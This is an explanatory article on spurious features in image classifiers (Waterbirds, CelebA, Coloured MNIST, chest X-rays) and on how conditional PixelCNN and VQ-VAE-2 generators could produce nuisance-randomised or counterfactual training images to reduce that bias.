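# Can images from generative models such as VQ-VAE-2 and PixelCNN teach a classifier to ignore spurious features?

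## What spurious features are, and how varied training images could remove them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "landbird". Engineers make one by feeding a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier usually works on new pictures that resemble the training pictures, but it can fail badly when the same kind of object appears in a different setting.

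The usual example of a spurious feature is the grass behind a cow. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, as Sauer and Geiger explain in *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021), so a grassy background is the simplest thing a network can link to the word "cow". Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

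Beery and colleagues then measured the effect on pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Their network misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41.04% of pictures from other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. The surrounding scenery therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, since lighting also changes with location.

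The discussion of such failures needs a few terms.

- The label (y) is what the classifier must predict, such as the type of bird.
- The nuisance (n) is a variable that affects the image but should not affect the prediction, such as the background. Many papers call it the spurious attribute.
- The content (c) is everything else that differs between images with the same label and nuisance, such as the bird's pose.
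- A spurious feature is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier is used. Grass is one, for cows.
- The bias level is the share of training images in which the nuisance takes the value that usually goes with the label. At 1 it always does. With two labels and two nuisance values, a bias level of 0.5 within each label means that the nuisance carries no information about the label.
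- A group is the set of all images that share one combination of label and nuisance, such as waterbirds on land.

### Why ordinary training picks up the easier feature

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), tries to find the network settings with the lowest average error on the training set. Suppose 95 of every 100 training birds stand on the matching background, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background classifies those 95 correctly. A rule that uses bills and feet can get at most five more right, and it is harder to learn.

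Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for which feature comes first. Let β_s be the strength of the spurious feature, β_c the strength of the right one, and α the bias level. In their simplified model of a network, the spurious feature dominates early training when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of images where the nuisance agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. At α = 0.95 the factor is 0.9, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird to outweigh it. At 0.75 it would need to be more than twice as strong, and at 0.5 it cannot outweigh the bird at any strength. Fazla and Hashemi do not strictly define "strength", so the formula shows a direction but does not give a number for a particular photograph collection. They checked the ordering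 on real pictures by separating birds from backgrounds, and the network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A rule takes L bits to state, and each training label then costs D extra bits on average because the rule predicts it imperfectly. With N images the total is L + N·D. The background rule has the smaller L and the bird rule the smaller D, so the bird rule becomes the cheaper one once

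N > (L_bird − L_background) / (D_background − D_bird).

In an invented example, the bird rule needs 10,000 more bits than the background rule, the bird determines the label completely, and the two labels are equally common. At a bias level of 0.95, the background leaves about 0.29 bits of doubt per label, and the learner switches to the bird rule at roughly 35,000 images. At 0.5, the background leaves a whole bit of doubt, and 10,000 images are enough. At 1, the background leaves no doubt, so no number of further images from the same source will help. Varying the background can therefore help where adding more images of the same kind cannot. On a benchmark of coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that real networks changed features along the path this account predicts. They also warn that very large training sets can push a network to rely on complicated cues that hold only in the environments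 it has seen.

A network that relies on the background to classify a bird has usually learned to recognise the bird too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on birds at bias levels of 0.5, 0.95 and 1. As the bias rose, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4%. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, all three networks scored about 94%. The fault was mostly in the last layer, which uses the features extracted by earlier layers to make a decision, and which gave the background too much weight. The networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which probably made the birds easier to learn, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without this pretraining.

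Newer models still have this problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes background correlations as a continuing source of error in the image encoders of vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. According to *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the usual evaluations of large vision-language models do not test for such errors.

### Four test beds

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets in which researchers know the nuisance and can count the groups.

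Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with added colour. In the version that Sauer and Geiger use, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training, with very little variation, and the test digits have random colours. An ordinary network scored 99.5% on the training images and 35.9% on the test images, where guessing would give 10%. Other papers use other versions, some with only two labels, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

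Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of lakes, oceans and forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their type. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

CelebA contains real photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair and the nuisance is the person's sex. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the counts for both datasets:

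| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond, male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
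| CelebA | blond, male | 1,387 | 180 |

In CelebA, only 6% of blond people are male, but people without blond hair are split almost evenly between the sexes. Although the bias level across the whole training set is only 55%, a network that answers "not blond" for every man would be right about 98% of them.

In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) selected chest X-rays from the hospital collection CheXpert to create a link between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. At bias level b, a share b of the men are healthy and a share b of the women have the disease. They score classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random diseased image receives a higher score than a random healthy one; 50% is equivalent to guessing. On test images without the artificial link, ordinary training gave an AUC of 91.4% at a bias level of 0.5, 81.8% at 0.95 and 50.3%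 at 1. Having 5% of training images that went against the link was therefore enough to preserve most of the classifier's ability to detect the disease.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide all of this. Imagine 1,000 test birds in roughly the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, and a classifier with these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 730 | 730 | 100% |
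| waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 95% |
| landbird on water | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| waterbird on land | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 97.3%, but it gets four in ten waterbirds on land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group, is therefore 60%. The counts are invented, but Sagawa and colleagues measured both of these accuracies for ordinary training on Waterbirds. On CelebA, they measured an average of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. They had in effect memorised the rare cases without learning a rule that carried over to new images.

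Baseline worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 60.0% with standard settings and 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data, while Luo and colleagues report 73.2%. An improvement therefore means little unless it is compared with the baseline in the same paper. Scores for the smallest groups are also noisy. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so a score near 41% has a standard error of almost four points. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that many methods raise worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy. They also question whether removing every spurious cue is wise, since context is often useful evidence.

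### The proposal

If the trouble is that the nuisance varies too little within each label, one remedy is to manufacture the missing variety:

1. Collect training images and record the label and the nuisance of each.
2. Train a generative model to produce an image for any requested label and nuisance. PixelCNN, which draws an image pixel by pixel, and VQ-VAE-2, which draws a compressed code and then decodes it, are two candidates.
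3. Choose labels and nuisances independently of each other, and generate an image for each pair.
4. Train the classifier on these images, with the requested label as the right answer.
5. Test it on real images.

In symbols, the training data follow p(y) p(n | y) p(x | y, n), where x is the image. The procedure replaces p(n | y) with p(n), which gives the nuisance-randomised distribution p(y) p(n) p(x | y, n). In this distribution the background is independent of the bird's label, so a classifier that uses only the background can do no better than always guessing the more common label. The method's success then depends on how well the generative model has learned p(x | y, n) for the rare pairs of label and background. To even out the backgrounds in Waterbirds this way, a generator would have to supply 3,314 images of landbirds on water and 1,001 of waterbirds on land, and it would have 56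 real examples of waterbirds on land to learn from.

Generators can supply this variety by making sampled images or counterfactual images. A sampled image is made from scratch for a chosen label and nuisance. A counterfactual image changes the nuisance in an existing image but keeps the label and content, such as by moving the same gull from sea to forest. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both on the X-rays. Counterfactual images tended to look more realistic, while sampled images were more diverse when few of the real images had complete labels.

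There are also three ways to use the images once they exist.

Generated images can replace the real training set. This keeps the original correlation out of training, but it also leaves out real photographs, and any flaws in the generator carry over into the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues note from earlier work in medical imaging that fully synthetic sets generally do worse than real sets with synthetic images added.

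Researchers more commonly add the generated images to the real set. Ibrahim and colleagues generate one image for each real one and reverse the proportions. If 95% of the men in the real images are healthy, 5% of the men in the generated images are, so half the men in the combined set are healthy.

The least demanding way to use generated images is to refit only the classifier's last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this technique with real images. They trained the network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer on a small set in which the groups were balanced. Generated images can replace the real ones in the balanced set, and a few hundred may be enough.

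The choice among these uses can matter a great deal. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% by adding generated images to the training set, to 85.9% by refitting the last layer on 624 of them, and to 89.5% by doing both. On CelebA, the same methods raised it from 44.6% to 49.8%, 79.5% and 85.7%, respectively. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, had already been trained on a huge outside collection of images, so these results don't show how well a generator trained only on the biased images would work.

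Supporters of generated images argue that a model that can combine each label with each nuisance feature can break the correlation between them and provide new examples of the rare groups. Sceptics reply that a generator learns from the same biased images as the classifier and can produce only what those images contained. Others would skip the generator and rebalance the real images by giving the rare groups more weight or discarding part of the common ones.

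## How PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2 generate images for a chosen label and nuisance value

PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2 are autoregressive models, which generate an image by sampling one value at a time, with probabilities that depend on the values already sampled. PixelCNN samples colour values, while VQ-VAE-2 samples entries from a learned codebook.

### PixelCNN

PixelCNN rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of an image x with M pixels into one factor per pixel:

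p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_M | x₁, …, x_{M−1}).

*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that generates an image pixel by pixel, row by row, starting at the top left. Within each pixel, the network predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities, one for each possible brightness of that color. A 32×32 image therefore takes 3,072 predictions.

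One convolutional network makes all of these predictions. A convolution computes each output from a small window of its input, using a grid of learned weights called a filter. An ordinary window would reveal the answer, because it includes the pixel being predicted and some of the pixels after it. PixelCNN therefore masks the filter by setting the weights at those positions to zero. Simple masks with 3×3 filters left out up to a quarter of the earlier pixels that should have informed a prediction. Van den Oord and colleagues removed this blind spot by running two stacks of layers, one for the rows above and one for the current row.

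During training the whole image is available, so the network predicts the values at every position in a single pass. Generating an image is much slower, because the program has to sample each value and feed it back into the network before it can sample the next.

The label enters through the gated layer, which computes

output = tanh(W_f ∗ x + V_fᵀh) ⊙ σ(W_g ∗ x + V_gᵀh).

Here x is the layer's input, ∗ is the masked convolution and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The function σ returns values between 0 and 1, so the right-hand factor acts as a gate that controls how much of the left-hand factor passes through. The vector h describes what the image should show. If h is all zeros except for a 1 at the chosen class, Vᵀh is the column of learned numbers for that class, which the layer adds at every position in the image. When the description includes where things should be, a variant first turns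 h into a spatial map.

On ImageNet, the class label supplies only about ten bits for the 3,072 colour values of a small image. Adding it barely changed the model's likelihood, the score that training maximises, but greatly improved how the samples looked. In debiasing, a nuisance such as land or water supplies at most one bit, so a network can partly ignore it with almost no loss in likelihood. To check whether the samples match the nuisance setting, an engineer therefore has to inspect them or score them with a classifier trained on balanced real images.

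### VQ-VAE-2

A 256×256 photograph has 196,608 colour values, and generating them one at a time is slow. In *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019) compress the photograph first and run the autoregressive model on the compressed version. Their model extends the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*.

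Training begins with an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder E turns the image into a grid of vectors. The codebook holds 512 vectors, each with 64 numbers. The program replaces every encoder vector by the nearest codebook vector e, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from the result. From then on, the codebook index is all that the program needs to store for each grid position. The training loss is

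L = ‖x − D(e)‖² + ‖sg[E(x)] − e‖² + β‖sg[e] − E(x)‖².

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when training adjusts the weights.

- The reconstruction term ‖x − D(e)‖² trains the decoder and the encoder. The codebook lookup has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in E(x) usually leaves the nearest entry the same. The training program therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output.
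- The codebook term ‖sg[E(x)] − e‖² moves the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output. In practice, Razavi and colleagues replace this term with a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to each entry.
- The commitment term β‖sg[e] − E(x)‖² moves the encoder's output towards the chosen entry, so that it does not keep switching between entries. They set β to 0.25.

Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 and the codebook holds the values 0 and 1. The lookup returns 1. The codebook term pulls that entry towards 0.9. The commitment term, which has a quarter of the weight, pulls the encoder's output towards 1.

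VQ-VAE-2 makes two maps of codes for each photograph. One 256×256 image passes through these stages:

| Stage | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Input | colour values | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 |
| Encoder, shrinking by 4 | features | 64 × 64 positions |
| Encoder, shrinking by 2 more, then lookup | top codes | 32 × 32 = 1,024 |
| Lookup on the larger grid, given the top codes | bottom codes | 64 × 64 = 4,096 |
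| Decoder, given both maps | rebuilt image | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 |

An index into 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the two maps take 46,080 bits, about 1/34 the size of the raw image. The top map mostly holds shape and layout, and the bottom map mostly holds texture. The compression loses some fine detail, which no later stage can restore.

So far the model can only compress and rebuild photographs. To generate new ones, it needs to know which codes tend to occur together. Razavi and colleagues therefore encode the entire training set and fit two PixelCNN-style networks to the codes. These are the priors:

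p(top codes | y) and p(bottom codes | top codes, y).

The top prior includes self-attention, which relates distant positions directly, because layout extends across the whole picture. The bottom prior omits it, since attention over 4,096 positions would take too much memory, and relies on the top codes for layout. To make an image, the program draws 1,024 top codes in sequence, then 4,096 bottom codes, and the decoder converts them in one pass. This takes 5,120 draws, whereas PixelCNN would need 196,608. The samples carry information about the classes, since an ImageNet classifier trained only on them classified 54.83% of real test photographs correctly.

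### Adding the nuisance to the label

The original image experiments stop short of what debiasing needs. Razavi and colleagues condition on the class label alone. The 2016 PixelCNN experiments condition on a class label or on a numerical summary of a face, and never on a label together with a separately recorded nuisance. The change is a small one, though. PixelCNN becomes

p(x | y, n) = ∏ p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}, y, n),

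and the priors of VQ-VAE-2 become

p(top | y, n) · p(bottom | top, y, n).

The conditioning vector h can have one entry for each group or separate entries for labels and nuisance values. Ten digits and ten colours need 100 entries in the first design and 20 in the second. If the rare group "waterbird on land" has its own entry in Waterbirds, the weights for that entry are trained on only 56 photographs. With separate entries, the layer adds one column of weights for "waterbird" and another for "land", and the land column is also trained on the 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land. This design assumes that land changes a layer's input in the same way for both types of bird, although later layers can still adjust the combination.

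The training set does not have to be balanced, because the model learns only what images look like given the label y and nuisance value n. The engineer chooses what proportion of the generated images has each combination of y and n.

In VQ-VAE-2, both priors should receive the nuisance value because a forest background, for example, affects both the layout in the top codes and the foliage texture in the bottom codes. The decoder does not need the nuisance value if the codes already contain all the information needed to produce the image.

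VQ-VAE-2 has an optional step that improves average sample quality by discarding images to which an ImageNet classifier assigns a low probability of the requested class. If an engineer trained this classifier on biased photographs, it would tend to reject waterbirds on land because it had learned to associate land with other birds. This would restore part of the correlation between bird and background that the generator was meant to remove.

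### Holding the content fixed

Neither model has a variable for content, so the bird's pose and the angle of the camera come from the random draws.

A standard way of making such draws shows where the content sits. To choose among several options with log-probabilities ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, the program draws a separate random number g_k for each option from the Gumbel distribution and takes the option with the largest total:

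choice = argmax_k (ℓ_k + g_k).

Each option is then chosen with exactly its intended probability. All the randomness is in the noise g, so the finished image is a fixed function of g, the label y and the nuisance value n: x = F(g, y, n). The noise is independent of y and n because the program draws it without using them.

The simplest way to keep the content is therefore to keep g and change n. Van den Oord and colleagues did something similar in 2016. They moved h gradually from one person's face to another's, used the same random seed for every image in the row, and got smooth transitions. A large step may still preserve little, because once one early pixel changes, the probabilities for all later pixels change too, and the same noise can then produce a different bird.

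There is also no single correct noise to reuse. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four options. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 before a change, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after it. Suppose the program drew option 2 before the change. One common method lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and drops a random point on it. After the change, the same point falls on option 3 if the options are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but on option 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders match the probabilities exactly, so no amount of data would show which is right.

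Switching from option 2 to option 3 is odd, because the change made option 3 less likely and left option 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel noise rules out such switches. In their example, it keeps option 2 about 77% of the time and otherwise moves to option 4. *TACC* (2026) separates variables with naturally ordered values from those without, and notes that Gumbel noise treats all options alike. That suits codebook entries, which have no meaningful order, but the points on a line may be the more natural choice for PixelCNN because brightness levels are ordered.

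Another approach with VQ-VAE-2 is to keep the top codes and resample the bottom ones for the new nuisance value. This could work for a nuisance that affects only texture, but it would fail for a background of sea or forest, because the top codes still contain the layout of the old background.

The engineer could also divide the image by region and keep only the codes that cover the bird. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) does this with video from cars. To show what a camera would have seen on a different path, the method moves the visible parts of the scene to their new positions, holds the corresponding codes fixed, and lets an autoregressive model generate the rest. This is harder with a PixelCNN prior because it works from top to bottom, so it generates the sky without any information about the fixed codes of the bird below.

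### Adding a content latent, and why the model may ignore it

The remaining approach is to give the content a variable of its own. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, an encoder turns each image into a short vector c, known as a latent, and a decoder models p(x | c, y, n). Training maximises

E[log p(x | c, y, n)] − KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c)).

The expectation E averages over the values of c that the encoder produces for the image. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes the information that c carries about the image, using KL to measure how far the encoder's output for this image, q(c | x), is from a fixed distribution p(c) that is the same for all images.

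A PixelCNN decoder can often avoid this penalty by ignoring c. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) explains why by treating the model as a method of compressing data. Sending an image by way of c takes extra bits unless the encoder matches the exact distribution of c given the image, and practical encoders never quite do. A strong autoregressive decoder can describe the image equally well without c, and so without the extra bits. Ignoring c is then the best solution to the training problem, so better optimisation will not make the model use it.

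Researchers have found several ways to keep the decoder from ignoring the latent. Chen and colleagues restrict the decoder to a small window of nearby pixels, which is enough for texture but forces the latent to carry shapes and layout. Makhzani and Frey (2017), in *PixelGAN Autoencoders*, split the KL term into two parts and drop the one that penalises information about the individual image. They also found that the latent tended to hold what was in the picture, such as the identity of a digit, when it added the same values at every position of a PixelCNN, but held the blurry overall layout when it entered as a map whose values varied by position. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) adds a second, simpler decoder that receives only the latent.

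A PixelCNN decoder does not always ignore its latent. According to *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022), one trained without batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, kept using its latent because long-range structure was hard for it to learn. A VQ-VAE also cannot reduce its KL term by removing information from its discrete codes, because its training assumes that all codes are equally likely, which makes the term constant. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this in 2017 on scenes from a video-game environment. They paired a PixelCNN decoder with just three codes per image, 27 bits in all, and the decoder still reproduced the layout of the rooms.

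Adding a content latent c to VQ-VAE-2 would probably cause difficulty in the priors. The decoder is a simple network that depends entirely on the codes, but the top prior is a powerful autoregressive model that could learn to predict the codes without using c.

### Leakage of the nuisance into the latent

A latent that the model does use may encode too much information. Pose and background are both large-scale properties of an image, so a latent designed to capture large-scale information is likely to encode both.

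Giving the nuisance directly to the decoder should keep it out of the latent. Training penalizes the information the latent carries, and repeating what the decoder already receives would add to that penalty without improving the reconstruction. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus tested this on handwritten digits in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018). They treated the identity of the digit as the nuisance, so the latent should have held only the handwriting style, and then trained a classifier to recover the digit from the latent. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

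| Parts of the VAE that receive the nuisance | Nuisance recovered from the latent |
|---|---|
| neither | 97.1% |
| decoder | 84.1% |
| encoder and decoder | 75.1% |

Conditioning removed some of the information about the nuisance from the latent, but most of it remained. In theory, a perfectly trained model's latent would be independent of the nuisance, but real encoders are approximations and training does not reach the ideal solution.

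Leakage is especially harmful to counterfactual images. If c still indicates water when the engineer sets n to land, the decoder receives contradictory information and may draw water, or a mixture, in an image that the training set records as land. Leakage is less of a problem when sampling from scratch, because c then comes from p(c) and is not tied to any particular background. But the decoder learned to use both c and n, so it may still follow a hint in c over the requested n.

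Adversarial censoring removes the information directly. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the nuisance from the latent, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If L is the ordinary VAE objective and r(n | c) the probability that the adversary assigns to the true nuisance, training solves

max over encoder and decoder, min over adversary, of L − λ log r(n | c).

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the nuisance. As Wang and colleagues raised λ, the adversary's accuracy fell towards chance, and L worsened only slightly as long as the decoder received the nuisance separately. Without it, the images deteriorated badly because the model had discarded information needed to generate them. Raising the KL penalty also hid the nuisance, but it removed other information too and produced blurrier digits.

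If the dataset is biased, the decoder should receive both the label y and the nuisance value n, and the adversary should try to predict the pair. When 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background, a latent that encodes the type of bird can be used to predict the background correctly 95% of the time. To prevent this, the encoder has to remove the type of bird too. This does no harm if the decoder receives the label separately, and content should be independent of both the label and the background anyway.

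*Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination via Leakage Filtering* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) splits the latent into a class part and a style part. It trains the decoder to ignore information that has leaked between the parts, rather than removing it from the latent. For two images of the same class, the decoder combines the class part of the first with the style part of the second, and the loss penalises any difference between the result and the second image. On handwritten digits, this worked better than an adversarial penalty.

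A narrow bottleneck can have a similar effect. In 2017, van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech recordings to a sequence 64 times shorter and gave the decoder the speaker's identity. When they encoded one person's speech and decoded it with another person's identity, the words stayed the same and the voice changed, though they judged this only by listening. Speech may also be an easier case than photographs, since the words and the voice are fairly separate to begin with.

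### Counterfactual images in three steps

A counterfactual image starts from a real photograph, and nobody knows the noise behind a real photograph. The standard procedure comes from the work of Judea Pearl on causality. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, apply it to images:

1. Infer the noise that is compatible with the photograph, given its actual label and nuisance (abduction).
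2. Change the nuisance (action).
3. Run the generator again with the inferred noise and the new nuisance (prediction).

Sampling from scratch has no inference step. The program draws noise from its usual distribution P(g), whereas the counterfactual procedure draws it from P(g | x). Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, describe this as the difference between an intervention, which concerns a whole population, and a counterfactual, which concerns one particular case.

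For a VAE whose decoder predicts an average value μ for each pixel with constant spread, Pawlowski and colleagues reduce the procedure to one line:

new image = x + μ(c, new n) − μ(c, old n).

If a pixel in a photograph has brightness 0.62 and the decoder predicts 0.60 for land and 0.35 for water, the new value is 0.35 plus the 0.02 difference between the photograph and the land prediction, or 0.37. Adding this difference keeps detail that the decoder could not produce. An image sampled from the same model would be blurry or noisy.

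In an autoregressive model, many different noise values produce the same image, so abduction must sample one at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an exact method for text that also works for pixels and codes. At each position, the program computes the log-probabilities ℓ_k from the real preceding values. It draws a total for the option that occurred from a standard Gumbel distribution. It then draws a total for each other option from a Gumbel distribution centred on that option's ℓ_k and truncated to stay below the first total. Subtracting ℓ_k from each total gives the noise. If the nuisance stays the same, this noise reproduces the original sequence exactly.

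In *Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing*, Dao, He and colleagues (2025) tried a related method on HART, a relative of VQ-VAE-2. HART draws 14 code maps from coarse to fine, and a text prompt takes the place of the label and nuisance value. They inferred the noise under a prompt describing the original image, then changed the prompt and regenerated the image with a blend of the inferred noise and fresh noise. On a benchmark of 700 images, this reduced the squared error outside the edited region by 60% compared with keeping the coarse maps and redrawing the finer ones from scratch. It also matched the new prompt slightly better.

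They had to depart from the theory to get these results. When they inferred the noise without a safety margin, tiny disturbances changed codes in parts of the image that should have stayed the same. They therefore forced the winning code to win by a wide margin, which favours preserving the original image over matching the true distribution of the noise. Large changes of pose or structure remained difficult. Because of compression, the rebuilt images also differed visibly from the originals even when the codes were reproduced exactly, and VQ-VAE-2 would have the same limitation.

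Most recent work on counterfactual images uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. In one version, only the starting noise is random, so the process can be run backwards to recover that noise from an image. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) both do this with the original attributes, then run the process forwards with the new ones. This avoids the random draw that autoregressive models need, although the recovery is exact only if the network predicts the noise perfectly.

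The ambiguity that Oberst and Sontag describe matters for debiasing mainly when the training method compares each new image with its original, for instance by penalising the classifier for giving them different answers. If the model is accurate and the noise is independent of label and nuisance, every valid definition of the noise yields the same distribution of images of waterbirds on land. The definitions differ only in which new image is paired with which original, and this pairing doesn't affect a classifier trained on the images one at a time.

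### Autoregressive image models in 2025 and 2026

PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2 are no longer competitive image generators, but their approach of compressing an image into codes and predicting the codes in order is still used. Dao and colleagues described diffusion as the dominant method in 2025 and reported that newer autoregressive models such as LlamaGen had reached comparable quality. The main weakness of autoregressive models was speed, because larger images need more codes. Visual autoregressive models (VAR) are faster because they predict a whole map of codes at once, from the coarsest map to the finest, which takes about 14 steps instead of thousands. HART adds a light diffusion stage to restore detail, and another model, MAR, uses no codebook. By 2026, autoregressive and diffusion models had partly merged. For example, *GIDE* (2026) edits images with diffusion language models, which fill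 in missing image codes over several passes, and infers their noise with a technique adapted from Dao and colleagues.

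## The case for generated images: randomising the nuisance breaks the correlation

An engineer with a conditional generator can choose the background for every bird image, instead of accepting whatever was behind the bird when it was photographed. The founding work on using this control against spurious correlations dates from 2020 and 2021, and its generators were much less capable than today's.

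### Why randomising works

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, put the argument in mathematical form. They suppose that a classifier will meet many situations D, such as different regions or hospitals, and that these differ in only one respect:

p_D(y, n, x) = p(y) · p_D(n | y) · p(x | y, n).

The share of each label, p(y), is the same everywhere. The distribution of images for a given label and nuisance, p(x | y, n), is also the same, because a cow on a beach looks much the same in any country. Only p_D(n | y), the frequency of each nuisance for a given label, changes, such as how often cows appear on beaches.

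The nuisance-randomised distribution, p(y) p(n) p(x | y, n), replaces the changing factor with one that ignores the label. Summing over all images leaves p(y, n) = p(y) p(n), and so

p(y | n) = p(y) p(n) / p(n) = p(y).

Knowing that a picture shows water then doesn't change the odds that the bird is a waterbird. Puli and colleagues take p(n) from the training set, but any distribution that gives every nuisance value some probability would work.

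The distribution p(x | y, n) is the same in every situation, so a generator that learns it from biased photographs can produce images for an unbiased collection. This requires every pairing of bird and background to occur at least occasionally in the training data.

Randomising leaves one difficulty, which is that some features mix the label and the nuisance, as when a lung looks brighter on an X-ray partly because of disease and partly because of the scanner. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy image made of two measurements, x₁ = y − n and x₂ = y + n, each with added noise. The sum x₁ + x₂ cancels the nuisance, but x₂ is less noisy, so the most accurate predictor gives it more weight. With their noise levels, the best predictor of y from nuisance-randomised data is 0.261x₁ + 0.435x₂, which equals 0.696y + 0.174n plus noise. This works well as long as n is independent of y. If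 the two are strongly opposed when the predictor is used, say n = −5y, it becomes −0.174y plus noise, which has the wrong sign on y.

Their remedy is to restrict the classifier to features r(x) for which the nuisance adds no further information about the label. For such features,

p(y | r) = p(y) p(r | y, n) / Σ_y′ p(y′) p(r | y′, n).

Everything on the right-hand side is the same in every situation D, so the prediction stays valid when the backgrounds change. Puli and colleagues prove that, when the score is the log-probability of the right label, this classifier does at least as well in every situation as one that ignores the image. They also prove that if the set contains features that make all the others redundant, the features with the most information about the label under the nuisance-randomised distribution are the best ones in every situation. The proofs assume the exact distribution,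 but a generator supplies only an estimate.

### Filling the small groups

A small example shows the effect on a training set. Take 1,000 real photographs, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds, at a bias level of 0.95. Then generate another 1,000 in the inverse proportions:

| Group | Real | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| waterbird on land | 25 | 475 | 500 |
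| landbird on water | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| landbird on land | 475 | 25 | 500 |

In the real set, 475 of the 500 birds on water are waterbirds, so the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. In the combined set, the background gives the right answer half the time. The generated images have to reverse the correlation to bring it down that far, because if the engineer spread them evenly, with 250 in each group, the combined bias level would still be 0.725.

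The recipe still reduces the bias if the generator makes some mistakes. Suppose one in five images requested with an unusual background shows the usual one instead. Then 95 of the 475 waterbirds intended to be on land appear on water, and the combined set has 595 waterbirds on water and 405 on land. The bias level is 0.595 instead of 0.5, still far below 0.95.

Of the 500 real pictures with a land background, 475 show landbirds, while 475 of the 500 generated pictures with a land background show waterbirds. A network that can recognise generated pictures, perhaps by their blur, could combine that clue with the background and be right 95% of the time without using the bird. Training only on generated images, in equal numbers for all four groups, would prevent this but give up the real photographs.

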